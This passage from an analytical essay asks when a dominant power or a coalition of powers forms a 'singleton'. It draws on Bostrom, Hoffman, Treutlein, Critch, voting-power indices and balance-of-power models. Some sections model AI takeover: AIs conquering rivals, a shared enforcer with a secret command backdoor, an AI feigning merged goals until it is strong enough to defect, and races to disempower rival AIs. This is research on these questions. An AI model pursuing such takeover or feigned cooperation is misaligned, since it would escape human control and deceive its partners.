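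The reply is that a common procedure binds a government and its domestic opposition. A party can block a budget by winning a vote, and if it loses the next vote, it obeys the law it opposed. Either outcome is a decision of the same state. In the missile example, no such procedure binds the rival, so it can ignore the ban even if 180 governments vote for it.

Stalin's refusal of the Baruch Plan shows how a rival differs from an opposition leader. As a rival, he could block the plan. If he had accepted the loss of his veto and abided by the votes that followed, he would have become more like an opposition leader.

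Living inside a state does not make someone part of its procedure. A general who accepts his dismissal is an official, but one who could refuse it and take his divisions with him is a challenger, even if his office is near the president's. Unions are a harder case, because a general strike can force a government to withdraw a law without any vote. If that happens once in a generation, the government still decides most major matters. But if the unions can do it whenever they like, the government is not the highest agency in the country, and either it governs jointly with the unions or nobody has the final say.

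The same reasoning applies to a power that sits on a world council. If it follows only the decisions it likes, its seat does not make it part of a larger agency.

### Need and convenience

Strong parties often bargain with weak ones when they don't have to. A government that could take a farm to build a road will usually try to buy it first. Hoffman gives three reasons why the stronger agents in today's world don't just take everything from the weaker ones: conquest is expensive, the most important resource is often the other person, and enslaving people destroys a lot of value. A dominant power could have these reasons to bargain even if nobody could stop it, so the second premise of the argument is true only of a power that has to bargain.

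One can tell whether a power has to negotiate by asking what would happen if the talks failed. If the farmer refuses every offer, the government can still go to court and take the farm. He can only delay the road and make it more expensive. The strongest state has no comparable way to take the missile if its rival refuses to give it up.

The losses a conflict would bring complicate this. In Hoffman's simple model of conflict, a stronger agent conquers a weaker one when it expects the captured resources to be worth more than anything else it could do with the same effort. On that account, a power makes the same calculation whether it holds back because trade is more profitable or because it would lose ten cities. The two cases differ in what the power would have left if it went ahead. It is bargaining from convenience if it could overrule the other side and still be supreme afterwards, and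 from need if the losses would endanger its survival or its supremacy.

Some cases fall between these. A war might kill a million of the dominant power's soldiers but leave its position intact, and "convenience" is a poor word for its reason to avoid that. One such war would not show that the power lacked the final say. A challenger that could inflict the same losses over every major decision would be different, because the dominant power would either give way or exhaust itself.

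The kind of damage a challenger can do also matters. Hoffman mentions victims that could make their own hardware or algorithms useless if someone conquered them. This protects them from a power that wants to use those things, but not from one that wants to ban them, since a state that destroys its own missile factories has complied with a ban on making missiles. A dominant power might therefore be able to forbid almost anything but still have to bargain for people's work.

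Convenience might be a weaker reason for AIs to bargain. Digital minds can copy themselves, so Hoffman thinks a conquering AI could use its rivals' resources as efficiently as they had. If such an AI kept bargaining, that would be better evidence that it had no choice. In a comment on the post, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a possible exception, an agent that values not seizing control. An outsider could easily mistake that agent's restraint for weakness.

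It is hard to tell from the parties' statements whether a dominant power makes concessions because it needs to or because they are convenient. A power that was forced to concede would like to appear generous, and a weak rival has good reason to exaggerate the threat it poses.

### Strength on one issue, or only in a coalition

A challenger may be able to block the strongest state on one matter and very little else. A rival with nuclear-armed submarines can deter an invasion, but its threat of nuclear war over fishing quotas would convince few people. The strongest state might therefore set the rules for fishing and shipping on every ocean, despite the rival's protests. Someone could then call that state a singleton with one exception, which is that it can't invade the rival.

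Whether a dominant power with a strong rival is a singleton depends on how much lies outside its control. If the rival can keep foreign troops and officials out of its territory, it also controls taxation there, and nobody can take the land away. Bostrom lists taxation and the allocation of territory among the major features that a singleton controls. A weapon useful only for defending the rival's homeland therefore also prevents the dominant power from enforcing most rules there, because its troops and officials can't enter.

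An island that makes the world's only supply of some medicine is in a weaker position. It might delay the world's health policy for a few years, until others learned to make the drug, but it could not block anything else. A dominant power that had to make concessions to the island in the meantime could still be a singleton, just as a national government can be sovereign while one company owns an important patent. Huntington's term "uni-multipolar" covers some mixtures of dominance and dependence, but applying it doesn't settle who has the final say.

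Challengers that are weak individually can also be strong as a coalition. Hoffman notes that an AI sufficiently stronger than each of its rivals might conquer them one by one, or the rivals might join forces to stop it, though only if they could detect its plans early enough. In a reply to a commenter, he describes a world in which a few big AIs or firms rent out less powerful assistants to people. Any one of the big players could gain by turning all its resources into a single system, but the others' assistants are watching and would combine to block it. These assistants count as a strong challenger because they would notice in time. A coalition that needed six months of arguing before it could win might not count as one if the dominant power could win in a month.

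### Challengers that are losing their strength

Suppose everyone knows that in ten years the strongest state will have a defence against its rival's warheads. The rival can still block the missile ban, but only until then, so one might think the strongest state is already in charge.

A temporary power to block is sometimes only a power to delay. The British House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, but the House of Commons has the final say. A declining challenger is in a similar position if the matter can wait. The missile ban probably can't wait, because in ten years the rival could sell the missile to twenty other countries. Delay is even more serious in Hanson's model, where a holdout gets harder to catch the longer it has been gone. Until the defence works, the dominant power expects to become a singleton but isn't one yet.

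The rival also has a reason to attack before its strength disappears. Hoffman describes how competitors who expect a singleton to form may stop weighing control of it against a future of mutually beneficial trade, and see only a choice between winning everything and getting nothing. He thinks this could lead them to put all their resources into an arms race.

The rival might also agree to give up its power in exchange for concessions, while its consent is still wanted. Hoffman imagines two AIs, the weaker of which holds 30 percent of their combined resources and negotiates its surrender. In return, the stronger AI changes its own goals so that it wants to spend up to 30 percent of the resources on what the weaker one valued. If the change is permanent, both AIs have shaped what the survivor will do, but only the survivor makes decisions from then on. On this account, the world is multipolar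 during the negotiation and may be a singleton afterward.

"Certain to fade" is also a forecast that may be wrong, because the rival can respond to the new defence by building more warheads or finding another way to deliver them.

### Where to draw the line

No exact point separates a strong challenger from a weak one. A rival with a thousand warheads that are sure to arrive can block the ban, but a rival with one warhead that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of arriving probably can't. The strongest state would start to give way somewhere between these two cases, depending on how badly it wants the ban. Hoffman conceded to Cotton-Barratt that the line between singletons and fairly cooperative multipolar worlds is "a bit blurry", and called this a major weakness of trying to divide the possibilities cleanly.

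A blurry line still leaves clear cases on either side. No exact number of soldiers separates a raid from an invasion, but the Normandy landings were clearly an invasion.

The more serious problem is that the argument is nearly true by definition. If a strong challenger is one that can block major decisions, a power that faces one can't make those decisions alone. The argument can't show that any particular power is in this position, because that depends on whether its rivals are strong in this sense. It still helps rule out bad evidence, such as the number of rivals or the size of the dominant power's economy.

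The second premise must also be narrowed to meet the objections. A dominant power is part of a multipolar system if some actor, or a coalition that can act in time, can block or reverse its decisions on major matters. That actor must not be bound by a common procedure to accept the result, and the dominant power must be unable to overrule it without endangering its own supremacy. Having challengers is not enough, so a world republic with an opposition and several resentful provinces could still count as a singleton. An empire with 99 percent of the world's wealth would not count as one if the holders of the remaining 1 percent could make it abandon the missile ban.

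The words "or reverse" cover a challenger that cannot stop a decision at first but can undo it later. For example, the strongest state might impose a missile ban on its rival by catching it unprepared, destroying all its missiles and sending in inspectors. If the rival could expel the inspectors two years later and safely rebuild, the ban would have lasted only as long as the rival tolerated it.

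## When cooperation among several powers amounts to a singleton

A world without a dominant power could still be a singleton. Bostrom described two ways this could happen. Cultures might converge on the same values, or a moral code might spread until everyone follows it. In Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, he discussed a third, in which separate powers unite by treaty. In each case, the agency at the top would consist of the cooperating parties and the values, moral code or treaty that unites them.

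### Shared values

Cultures with the same basic values count as one agency in Bostrom's broad sense, even without a joint council, because they could solve coordination problems. For example, two cultures that both want the galaxy's resources to last have no reason to race for them, since neither gains by arriving first. In the framework *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman similarly assumes that agents will coordinate well enough to count as a single agent if they have the same utility function, which is a numerical score of how much an agent values each possible outcome.

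The cultures have to want the same world, not just give the same answer when asked about their values. If each wants its own descendants to fill the galaxy, both will answer "our own people first", and they will fight. Shared values also don't guarantee shared beliefs. Two cultures might both want to stop a plague but disagree about whether a vaccine is safe, so one blocks the other's shipments of it. They would need a way to settle questions of fact before they could act as one.

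A world like this might have no army to put down a rebellion. On Bostrom's assumption it wouldn't need one, because anyone advanced enough to rebel successfully would already share the common values. But if even one advanced culture didn't come to share them, the others would need the power to stop it.

### A code that enforces itself

The parties can keep different goals under a moral code whose followers favour one another. Whether outsiders gain by joining depends on how many followers there already are. As an invented example, suppose there are 200 states, that following the code costs each follower $6 billion a year, and that each follower gives every other follower trade terms worth $100 million a year. With 40 followers, a selfish state would gain $4 billion by joining and pay $6 billion, so it would stay out. With more than 60, it would gain more than it paid, and each new follower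 would increase the benefit of following the code for the others.

A code that everyone follows may not be prescriptive enough to make a singleton. If it only required states to keep their promises, states that had never promised to disarm could run an arms race without breaking it. To stop the race, the code would have to specify how many missiles each state may keep and what happens to a state that builds more.

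The code would also have to cover cases that nobody foresaw. If half the followers think a new laser weapon counts as a missile and half don't, each half may start punishing the other for breaking the code. So the followers would need a court, or judgement so similar that they rarely disagree.

The code must also bind its strongest followers. In the example, a state that everyone else shuts out loses about $20 billion a year in trade. If it could seize $50 billion a year by attacking its neighbours, the loss of trade would not deter it, and the other followers would need enough force to stop it. Without that force, the strongest state would follow the code only when it wanted to.

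### Unification by treaty

Powers can sign a treaty without sharing values or waiting for a code to spread. Bostrom's chapter is about a world where several powers still exist after superintelligent machines arrive. These powers could gain a great deal by avoiding wars and races, but they would first have to agree on terms and then make sure everyone complied.

If a treaty creates a singleton, the agency is whatever makes and enforces decisions under the treaty, not the treaty itself. That might be an assembly with its own army, a machine, or the members themselves acting by an agreed procedure. Two unions could have identical treaties, but only one might have a body whose decisions its strongest members can't refuse.

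### Cotton-Barratt and Hoffman

In May 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt commented on *Paths to singleton* that he would have defined singletons to include "cooperative singletons", worlds that act "in a consistently unified way" because actors with originally distinct goals cooperate enough. AIs could get there by trading utility functions, each giving up its own goals for a compromise. Cotton-Barratt thought there were also smoother ways, and asked whether Hoffman would call the result a singleton or a stable multipolar outcome.

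In his June reply, Hoffman granted that the line between a singleton and a cooperative multipolar world is blurry, and he gave a case from each side of it. In one, many AIs with different interests expect that some of them may later become much stronger than others. Most of them agree to share power, and together they design an oversight system that can take them over at will but only enforces the agreement. They might also give the system a much broader mandate that blends their goals.

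In the other case, the AIs never build a common enforcer, because doing so would take too many resources up front compared with an occasional conflict. For most of the future they gain more by expanding towards unused resources than by fighting over what others hold, and they set up trade as the need arises. Hoffman called this "essentially multipolar". He said the same of a world where everyone is permanently at war but nobody wins, because defence is easier than attack.

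The AIs in the first case have a reason to act early. An AI that doesn't yet know how strong it will be may accept an enforcer as insurance against ending up weak, but once it knows it will be the strongest, it has little reason to agree to one.

Cotton-Barratt's definition depends on how the world behaves, while Hoffman's two cases differ in what would happen to a party that stopped cooperating, so the two approaches can lead to different classifications of the same world. Hoffman's traders might go a thousand years without a fight and look quite unified. If one of them then found an easy way to conquer the others, each of them would resist, but there would be no common authority to stop it. The AIs with the oversight system might quarrel constantly about everything except the power-sharing agreement. Their behaviour would not look unified, but an agency above them could still stop any of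 them from taking over.

Under Bostrom's security test, only the quarrelling AIs could be in a singleton. Hoffman's cases are therefore a better guide to whether AIs form a singleton than how united they appear. The exception is AIs that have permanently adopted the same compromise goals. They would have no wish to defect, so they might act as one agency without an enforcer.

### Maximizing the same sum

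In economics, a compromise goal can be expressed precisely as a weighted sum of utilities, which multiplies each party's utility by a fixed weight and adds the results. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that, under certain conditions, cooperating parties reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum.

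In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Alice gets one point of utility from every unit that either of them spends on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns. For either spender, producing x points for Bob takes x²/2 units, so one point takes half a unit, two take 2 units and three take 4.5.

If each of them spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 points and Bob gets about 3.16.

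Suppose instead that both agree to count a point for Bob as worth two points for Alice. Each of them now maximizes

Alice's utility + 2 × Bob's utility.

Each keeps producing points for Bob until Alice's loss from producing more would outweigh Bob's gain in the sum. That happens after two points, so each spends 2 units on Bob and the rest on Alice. Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 points and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4, which is better for both.

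Now suppose they use different weights. Alice counts a point for Bob as worth one of her own, and Bob counts it as worth three of hers. Alice spends half a unit on Bob and produces one point for him. Bob spends 4.5 units on himself and produces three. He still gets 4 points, but Alice gets only 9.5 + 0.5 = 10. They have wasted a unit, because Alice could have produced Bob's last point with much less than he used.

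Treutlein's proof that different weights always cause waste assumes that each party's utility is the sum of the parties' contributions to it, and that the limits of what each party can contribute form a smooth curve. If the curve has a kink, slightly different weights can lead to the same choice and so cause no waste.

The result doesn't determine the weights, and the weight of two on Bob's utility was chosen for convenience. A standard proposal, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. Here it gives Bob a weight of about 1.92, and Alice gets roughly 11.3 points and Bob 3.84. Some methods that look neutral do worse. In another of Treutlein's examples, scaling both utility functions to have the same variance leads to a compromise in which one party loses a point so that the other can gain three. The losing party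 would have been better off without a deal, so it has no reason to join.

Parties can maximize the same sum without forming a singleton. Every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted sum, however the parties reached it. Alice and Bob could get their 11 and 4 points through a hard one-off bargain and refuse to deal with each other next year. Treutlein's model is about agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can't communicate or enforce anything. They might all pursue the same sum, but none of them could stop another from changing its mind, and Bostrom treats agencies out of causal contact as separate.

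A singleton doesn't have to be efficient either. A world government might waste a tenth of the world's income on duplicate ministries and still have the final say everywhere.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

In the example above, Alice and Bob agree about what their spending will achieve. Real powers often disagree about what will happen, and this changes the best contract between them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch worked on this problem to make it easier for two nations to share a powerful AI instead of racing to build one each. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two parties who agree on a policy for a machine that will then act for both of them. "Negotiable" refers to the bargaining over that policy, and reinforcement learning is a way of training machines by reward.

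*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. A robot will give the whole cake to Alice or to Bob, or give each of them half. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

A robot that always splits the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this contract, which is in effect a bet on the colour. A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out, because it does the same thing whatever the colour. It splits the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, gives her all of it if her share is higher, and gives Bob all of it if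 her share is lower.

The weights in the optimal contract therefore have to change. At every step, the machine multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. If Alice and Bob start with a weight of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She now has nine times his weight, so the machine gives her the cake. If they had held the same beliefs, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor, and the contract would have reduced to a fixed weighted sum.

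Small disagreements about probabilities can add up to a large shift in weight. Suppose two states start with equal weights, and the first gives each of ten events a probability of 60 percent while the second gives each 40 percent. If all ten events happen, the first state has 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, times the weight of the second. The second state's share of the total falls from half to less than 2 percent.

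An ordinary agent changes its beliefs when it sees new evidence but keeps its goals. A union with such a contract also changes how much weight it gives each member's goals, depending on who predicted better. Critch shows that the union's policy is still the best one for a single imaginary agent who believes a hidden coin flip decided whether the world works as Alice believes and her goals are the right ones, or it works as Bob believes and his are. For that agent, evidence about the world is also evidence about what to value.

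Bostrom doesn't require a singleton to have constant goals, and many elections would change the goals of a democratic world republic. So a union can still be a singleton if its members' weights shift.

Such bets make the union harder to hold together. Alice and Bob each expected to gain from the bet, but one of them gets no cake. Somebody who thought red and green equally likely would have expected each of them to get only 15 from the bet, less than the 20 from splitting. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the implicit bets are settled. The state with 2 percent of the weight will probably want a new contract, and if it still has a strong army, it may get one.

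The mathematics also assumes a single machine that carries out the agreed policy, so it describes how a unified agency should act once the parties have created it. It doesn't show that they would create it or that they would be unable to take back control. Critch lists other gaps, including what each party could get by walking away and whether it has reason to lie about its beliefs or goals. He also points out that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal, though no one would expect two nations to agree on it.

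### When a group is an agent

Philosophers have asked more generally when a group counts as an agent. *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, argues that an agent needs some representation of how things are, some motivation about how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group can have all three if it is organised the right way, but simple majority voting may not be enough.

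Suppose three powers, A, B and C, sit on a council that has to decide whether to use force against a state accused of building a banned missile.

| | Has it built the missile? | Would that justify force? | Should the council use force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each power's own answers are consistent. The council has found that the state built the missile and that this would justify force, yet it has voted against using force. List and Pettit conclude that a group which wants consistent views can't always settle each question by a separate majority vote. The council could instead, for example, vote only on the first two questions and accept what follows from those answers. It would then use force although two of its three members opposed that.

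At that point B and C have to decide whether to send their troops. If they do, the council can make its own decisions and act on them. If they stay home whenever they dislike a result, the council is only a meeting place for three powers, even though it has a building and a voting rule.

An ordinary company can be an agent in this sense, so being one falls far short of being a singleton. But this sense may be stricter than Bostrom's in one respect. Cultures that had converged on the same values but never deliberated together would have no procedure for forming a joint view, so it is doubtful whether List and Pettit would call them one agent.

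In an older online discussion of AI, one participant argued that a coalition grows by enlisting new members, so it can take in a rogue AI, while a singleton tries to preserve its own values and must defeat the rogue. The coalition's goals can also shift as patient members gain power over impatient ones. Another participant replied that a single agent with suitable values could also grow by assimilation and compromise, and that one formed from a global government would probably include nearly everyone from the start.

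The reply is right about growth, since a company that expands by friendly mergers is as much a single company as one that drives its rivals out of business. The point about shifting goals is more useful, because goals can shift in two ways. Under Critch's contract, the weights change by a rule that the parties accepted at the start. In a coalition whose patient members have grown strong, the weights may change because those members demand a better deal and the others can't refuse. A union can remain a single agency while its weights change in the first way, but the second is bargaining between separate powers.

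### Four practical tests

Whether a union of powers has the final say over its own members depends largely on four questions.

- **Exit.** Can a member leave without the others forcing it back?
- **Renegotiation.** Can a member reopen the terms by threatening to stop cooperating, instead of using the union's own procedure?
- **Independent force.** Does a member command forces that could resist the union, alone or with a few other members?
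- **Enforcement.** Can a member block action against itself?

Each "yes" for a strong member is evidence that the world is still multipolar. The answers should describe what would happen in practice. For example, whether a member can leave depends more on whether the others could and would stop it, such as by invading, than on whether the rules allow it to leave.

The union must also include every power strong enough to challenge it. If three great powers merge completely and two others stay outside, the merged state may well be dominant, but it still faces strong challengers.

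| | Trade pact | Arms treaty | Jointly built enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a member leave? | Yes, usually after giving notice | Yes, if it is strong enough to bear the response | No |
| Can it reopen the terms by threat? | Yes | Yes, if the others fear its weapons | No |
| Does it keep independent force? | Yes | Yes, within the agreed limits | Perhaps, but too little to resist |
| Can it block enforcement against itself? | Yes, by ignoring the ruling and accepting the penalty | Yes, if it is strong | No |

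A trade pact can be very unified in its own field. Its members might charge the same tariffs and send one negotiator to talks with outsiders. When a member breaks a ruling, the usual penalty is higher tariffs from the others, and a member that cares enough will accept the tariffs and keep breaking the ruling. Leaving might be ruinous for a small country that sells most of its goods to the others, so in practice it can't leave. That gives the pact power over the small country but not over its largest members, and a singleton needs power over both.

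The exit test also matters for whether a union lasts. Treutlein calls a compromise stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving, and shows that the Nash bargaining solution sometimes fails this condition. For example, a union might give each of its three members 10 points when each would get at most 5 alone. If two of them could get 12 each by forming a smaller union, they have a reason to leave, even though all three do better in the full union than alone.

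Arms treaties bear more directly on supremacy, but they usually let each member judge its own safety. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

A stricter treaty might have no exit clause and commit all members to act together against any violator. Suppose five equally strong powers sign it. If one cheats, the other four can probably force it to stop. If two cheat together, the outcome of a war against the other three is much less certain, and if three cheat together, they would probably win.

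Enough rebellious citizens could overthrow any republic, just as a coalition of some of the five powers could overthrow the treaty, but the citizens would first have to find one another, arm themselves and choose leaders while the government tried to stop them. The five powers already have armies and commanders, so they could form a coalition just by agreeing to. The treaty would come closer to creating a singleton if the members handed most of their forces to a common command that stayed loyal when governments quarrelled.

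A jointly built enforcer of the kind Hoffman described is the strongest case for a cooperative singleton. It can take over any of the powers that built it, so none of them can leave or resist. Its mandate may be narrow, but like Bostrom's discreet machine, it could control much more than it does.

Whether the agreement creates a singleton depends partly on how the machine is built. If one member has built in a secret way to give the machine orders, that member is the highest agency and the others have disarmed for its benefit. If any member can switch the machine off alone, each can block enforcement against itself, so the machine works only while every member permits it. A switch that works only when all the members use it together leaves the final decision with them as a body, and no single member can use it to escape enforcement. The world may also remain multipolar for some time after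 the members sign the agreement, because any strong member can back out until the machine is able to overpower them.

The four tests give the wrong answer for parties whose goals have permanently merged. Suppose two AIs have each replaced their own goals with the same weighted sum of both, and neither can change back. Each still has its own weapons and could leave, so the answer to all four questions is yes. But neither would want to leave, because both are trying to bring about the same world. Independent force endangers a union only if its owner might someday use it against the others. That is always possible with human states, because governments and their aims change, but it may not be possible with the two AIs. Each AI would still have to be sure that the other's change of goals was real, and one that was only pretending would have good reason to behave the same way until it was strong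 enough to stop pretending.

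## What formal models say about the threshold of control

How strong a challenger must be to resist a dominant power, or a member to defy a union, depends on how strong everyone else is. Theorists make assumptions about what each party wants and can do, then calculate the point at which a leader no longer needs anyone's consent. Three of their models are useful here because they measure strength in different units: votes, resources and time.

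The examples for votes and resources use the same three invented worlds, in which powers A, B and C divide 100 units 45/35/20, 50/30/20 or 60/25/15. The powers do not represent real states.

### Votes

In a weighted voting game, each member has a fixed number of votes, and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a quota, here 51. A member is a veto player if no proposal can pass without its votes. It is a dictator if it can also pass any proposal by itself.

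For everyone in between, the number of votes is a poor guide to influence, and the Banzhaf index is a better one. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, although it is named after John Banzhaf. In any combination of members that can pass a proposal, a member's vote is decisive if switching it from yes to no would defeat the proposal. A member's index is the number of combinations in which its vote is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

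When A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20 votes, any two of them can pass a proposal. If only two vote yes, both are decisive, which gives six decisive votes across the three possible pairs. If all three vote yes, nobody is decisive, because any two would still have enough votes. Each member casts two of the six decisive votes and so has a power index of 1/3, which means C has as much power with 20 votes as A has with 45.

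If A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 votes, B and C together have 50, one short of the 51 needed to pass a proposal. The combinations that pass are A with B, A with C, and all three. A is decisive in all of them, B only in the first and C only in the second. A can therefore block any proposal but needs B or C to pass one.

With 60/25/15, A needs nobody. B and C have 40 votes between them, and those votes never make any difference.

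| Votes of A, B and C | Banzhaf index | A's position |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | No more powerful than the others |
| 50, 30, 20 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | Veto player |
| 60, 25, 15 | 1, 0, 0 | Dictator |

Under this quota, a member needs 50 votes to veto and 51 to be a dictator. A higher quota widens the gap. If the quota is 67, a member needs 34 votes to veto and 67 to be a dictator. A's 60 votes would then give it an index of only 3/5, and B and C could block it by voting together. A dominant power that faces a strong coalition is in much the same position.

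A veto also gives a leader only limited control, because it can only keep things as they are, and during an arms race that means the race continues. With 50 votes, A could block any treaty it disliked, but it would need votes from B or C to ban a missile.

The index counts every combination equally, but real powers have friends and enemies. If B and C are enemies who never vote for the same proposal, A becomes a veto player with only 45 votes. The fractions also depend on the choice of index. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed one in 1954 based on who tips the vote when members join a coalition one at a time. It gives A 2/3 instead of 3/5 in the middle case but agrees with Banzhaf's in the other two.

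A bigger limitation is that the model assumes everyone obeys the result. If A, B and C do obey, their council may already be the highest agency, and the index describes only how they share control of it. Weighted voting belongs to cooperative game theory. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* (Ray 2007) explains that this tradition treats agreements as binding without examining what makes them so.

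### Resources

Balance-of-power models have no council. *The Balance of Power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) and *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) study systems of states with no government above them. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook give each state an amount of a single divisible resource. Each state wants as much of the resource as it can get, and the amount it holds also measures its ability to overcome its adversaries.

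If allies can add their resources together and the larger side always wins, a state with more than half of all resources can defeat everyone else combined. Below that threshold, the others can stop it if they act together. A chapter of the 1989 book, *System stability and the balance of power*, opens with Quincy Wright's 1942 remark that an aggressor should expect to meet "an invincible combination of the others".

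The 1989 book distinguishes two kinds of stability. System stability means that no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. Resource stability means that the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a study that simulates such systems over the internet, describes system stability in both works in similar terms, as every state being able to guarantee its own survival. A state might guarantee its survival and still lose some of its resources.

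That can happen when A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20 units. Suppose A and B attack C. C can offer A 5 units to stop fighting, which would bring A to 50. A could hardly expect more from the war, because B can't safely let A pass 50. If it did, A could turn on B next. So A accepts, and C survives with 15 units. C could try to buy off B instead, but bringing B to 50 would take 15 units.

The argument depends on B weighing its own survival against growth. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders temper their desire for resources with the goal of keeping their countries alive. If B cared only about growing, it might help A finish the war and then be eliminated next. Rivalry between the attackers therefore protects the victim. This fits Wagner's finding that conflict of interest promotes stability. He shows that constant-sum systems,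 in which one state's gain is always another's loss, can be stable with any number of states from two to five, and that in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number.

When A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units, A is as strong as B and C combined, so neither side can count on defeating the other. B and C have good reason not to fight each other, because A could join in and end up with more than half of the total. They also have to stop making concessions. Ceding five units to A kept C safe when A had 45, but now that A has 50, one more unit would let it conquer both of them.

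If A, B and C hold shares of 60, 25 and 15, A can defeat B and C combined, 60 to 40. B and C have nothing useful to offer A, because it can take whatever they withhold. Neither can guarantee its own survival, and the system is unstable.

The threshold is almost the same as in the vote with a quota of 51, but the smaller powers fare differently in the two models. In the first world, C had as much voting power as A, but here it must give up a quarter of its resources to survive.

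The 1989 book adds economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography to the theory. Invented numbers can illustrate the effects of growth and geography. If A starts with 45 of 100 units and grows by 4 percent a year while B and C grow by 1 percent, A passes half of the total after seven years, so B and C have a reason to attack before then. Distance also helps B and C, because A may not be able to use all its strength far from home. If A has 60 of 100 units but only two thirds of its strength can reach the battlefield, it fights with 40, the same as B and C have at home. A would then need more than 60 percent of the world's resources to be sure of winning.

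C's concession might also fail to stop the war. In models with two states, if both know the facts and can keep their promises, there is always a deal that both prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that this result depends on there being only two states. In his three-player game, war is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

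Crossing the threshold is also separate from how often wars occur. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, describes a long dispute over whether an even distribution of power or a preponderance is more stable, in which statistical studies had supported both sides.

### A small state with nuclear weapons

The half-of-resources threshold works only if states' strengths can be added together. Nuclear weapons break that assumption, because they let a poor state do enormous damage to a rich one. Suppose A has 60 units of resources, B has 38 and C has 2, but C has spent some of its resources on nuclear warheads that A can't find. By simple addition, A can defeat B and C together with 20 units to spare, but C could still do enormous damage to A.

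If A attacks C, however, C's warheads destroy 25 of A's units, even though C has only one thirtieth of A's resources. A wipes out C but is left with 35 units against B's 38. B now has more than half of the 73 units remaining in the world and can conquer A.

No single number can represent C's strength in this example. Its 2 units can destroy 25 when A attacks, but they would be of little use if C wanted to occupy another country. Nor can C's contribution to an alliance be counted as 2 units, because it depends on whether C would risk its own destruction by using its warheads to defend its allies, and A may doubt that it would.

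The exception would disappear if A could disable all the warheads before C fired them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an artificial superintelligence would struggle to do this, because it would have to succeed before rivals realized what was happening and intervened. States can also isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, which would keep out disabling cyberattacks. This is a reasoned judgement about a technology nobody has seen, but it gives some reason to doubt that a large lead in AI would by itself make a dominant power a singleton.

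### Time

An attacker might not need more resources than its rival if it can strike before the rival is ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model such a race between AIs in *The Polarity Problem*. They circulated the paper as a draft for comment, and PhilArchive's list of Kirk-Giannini's papers includes no published version. The title refers to the problem of working out how likely a single AI is to end up shaping the future, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists.

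The simplest version has two AIs. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is pursuing its goals independently and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Both takeoffs last equally long, but the second AI (the follower) starts later than the first (the leader), by a delay called the lag time. After takeoff, the leader needs time to plan and carry out an attack (the attack time), and the follower needs time to protect itself (the defence time). An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not finished its defence, and always fails against one that has.

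The leader can therefore strike once the takeoff time and the attack time have passed. The follower is safe once the lag time, the takeoff time and the defence time have passed. Takeoff time is in both sums, so it cancels out, and the leader wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

For example, if an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins by one day. If both AIs had fewer resources, so that attacking and defending each took 50% longer while the lag stayed the same, the attack would take 150 days, but the follower would be safe after 75 + 51 = 126 days.

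This version makes other strong assumptions. The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend, and both do so as soon as possible. Each knows who is ahead, but not what the other has decided. There is only one round, and they can't avoid the conflict by bargaining.

Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. One method uses only the order of the three times. The leader is sure to win if defending takes longer than attacking, or if the lag is longer than the attack. They illustrate this with somebody who expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack.

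| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

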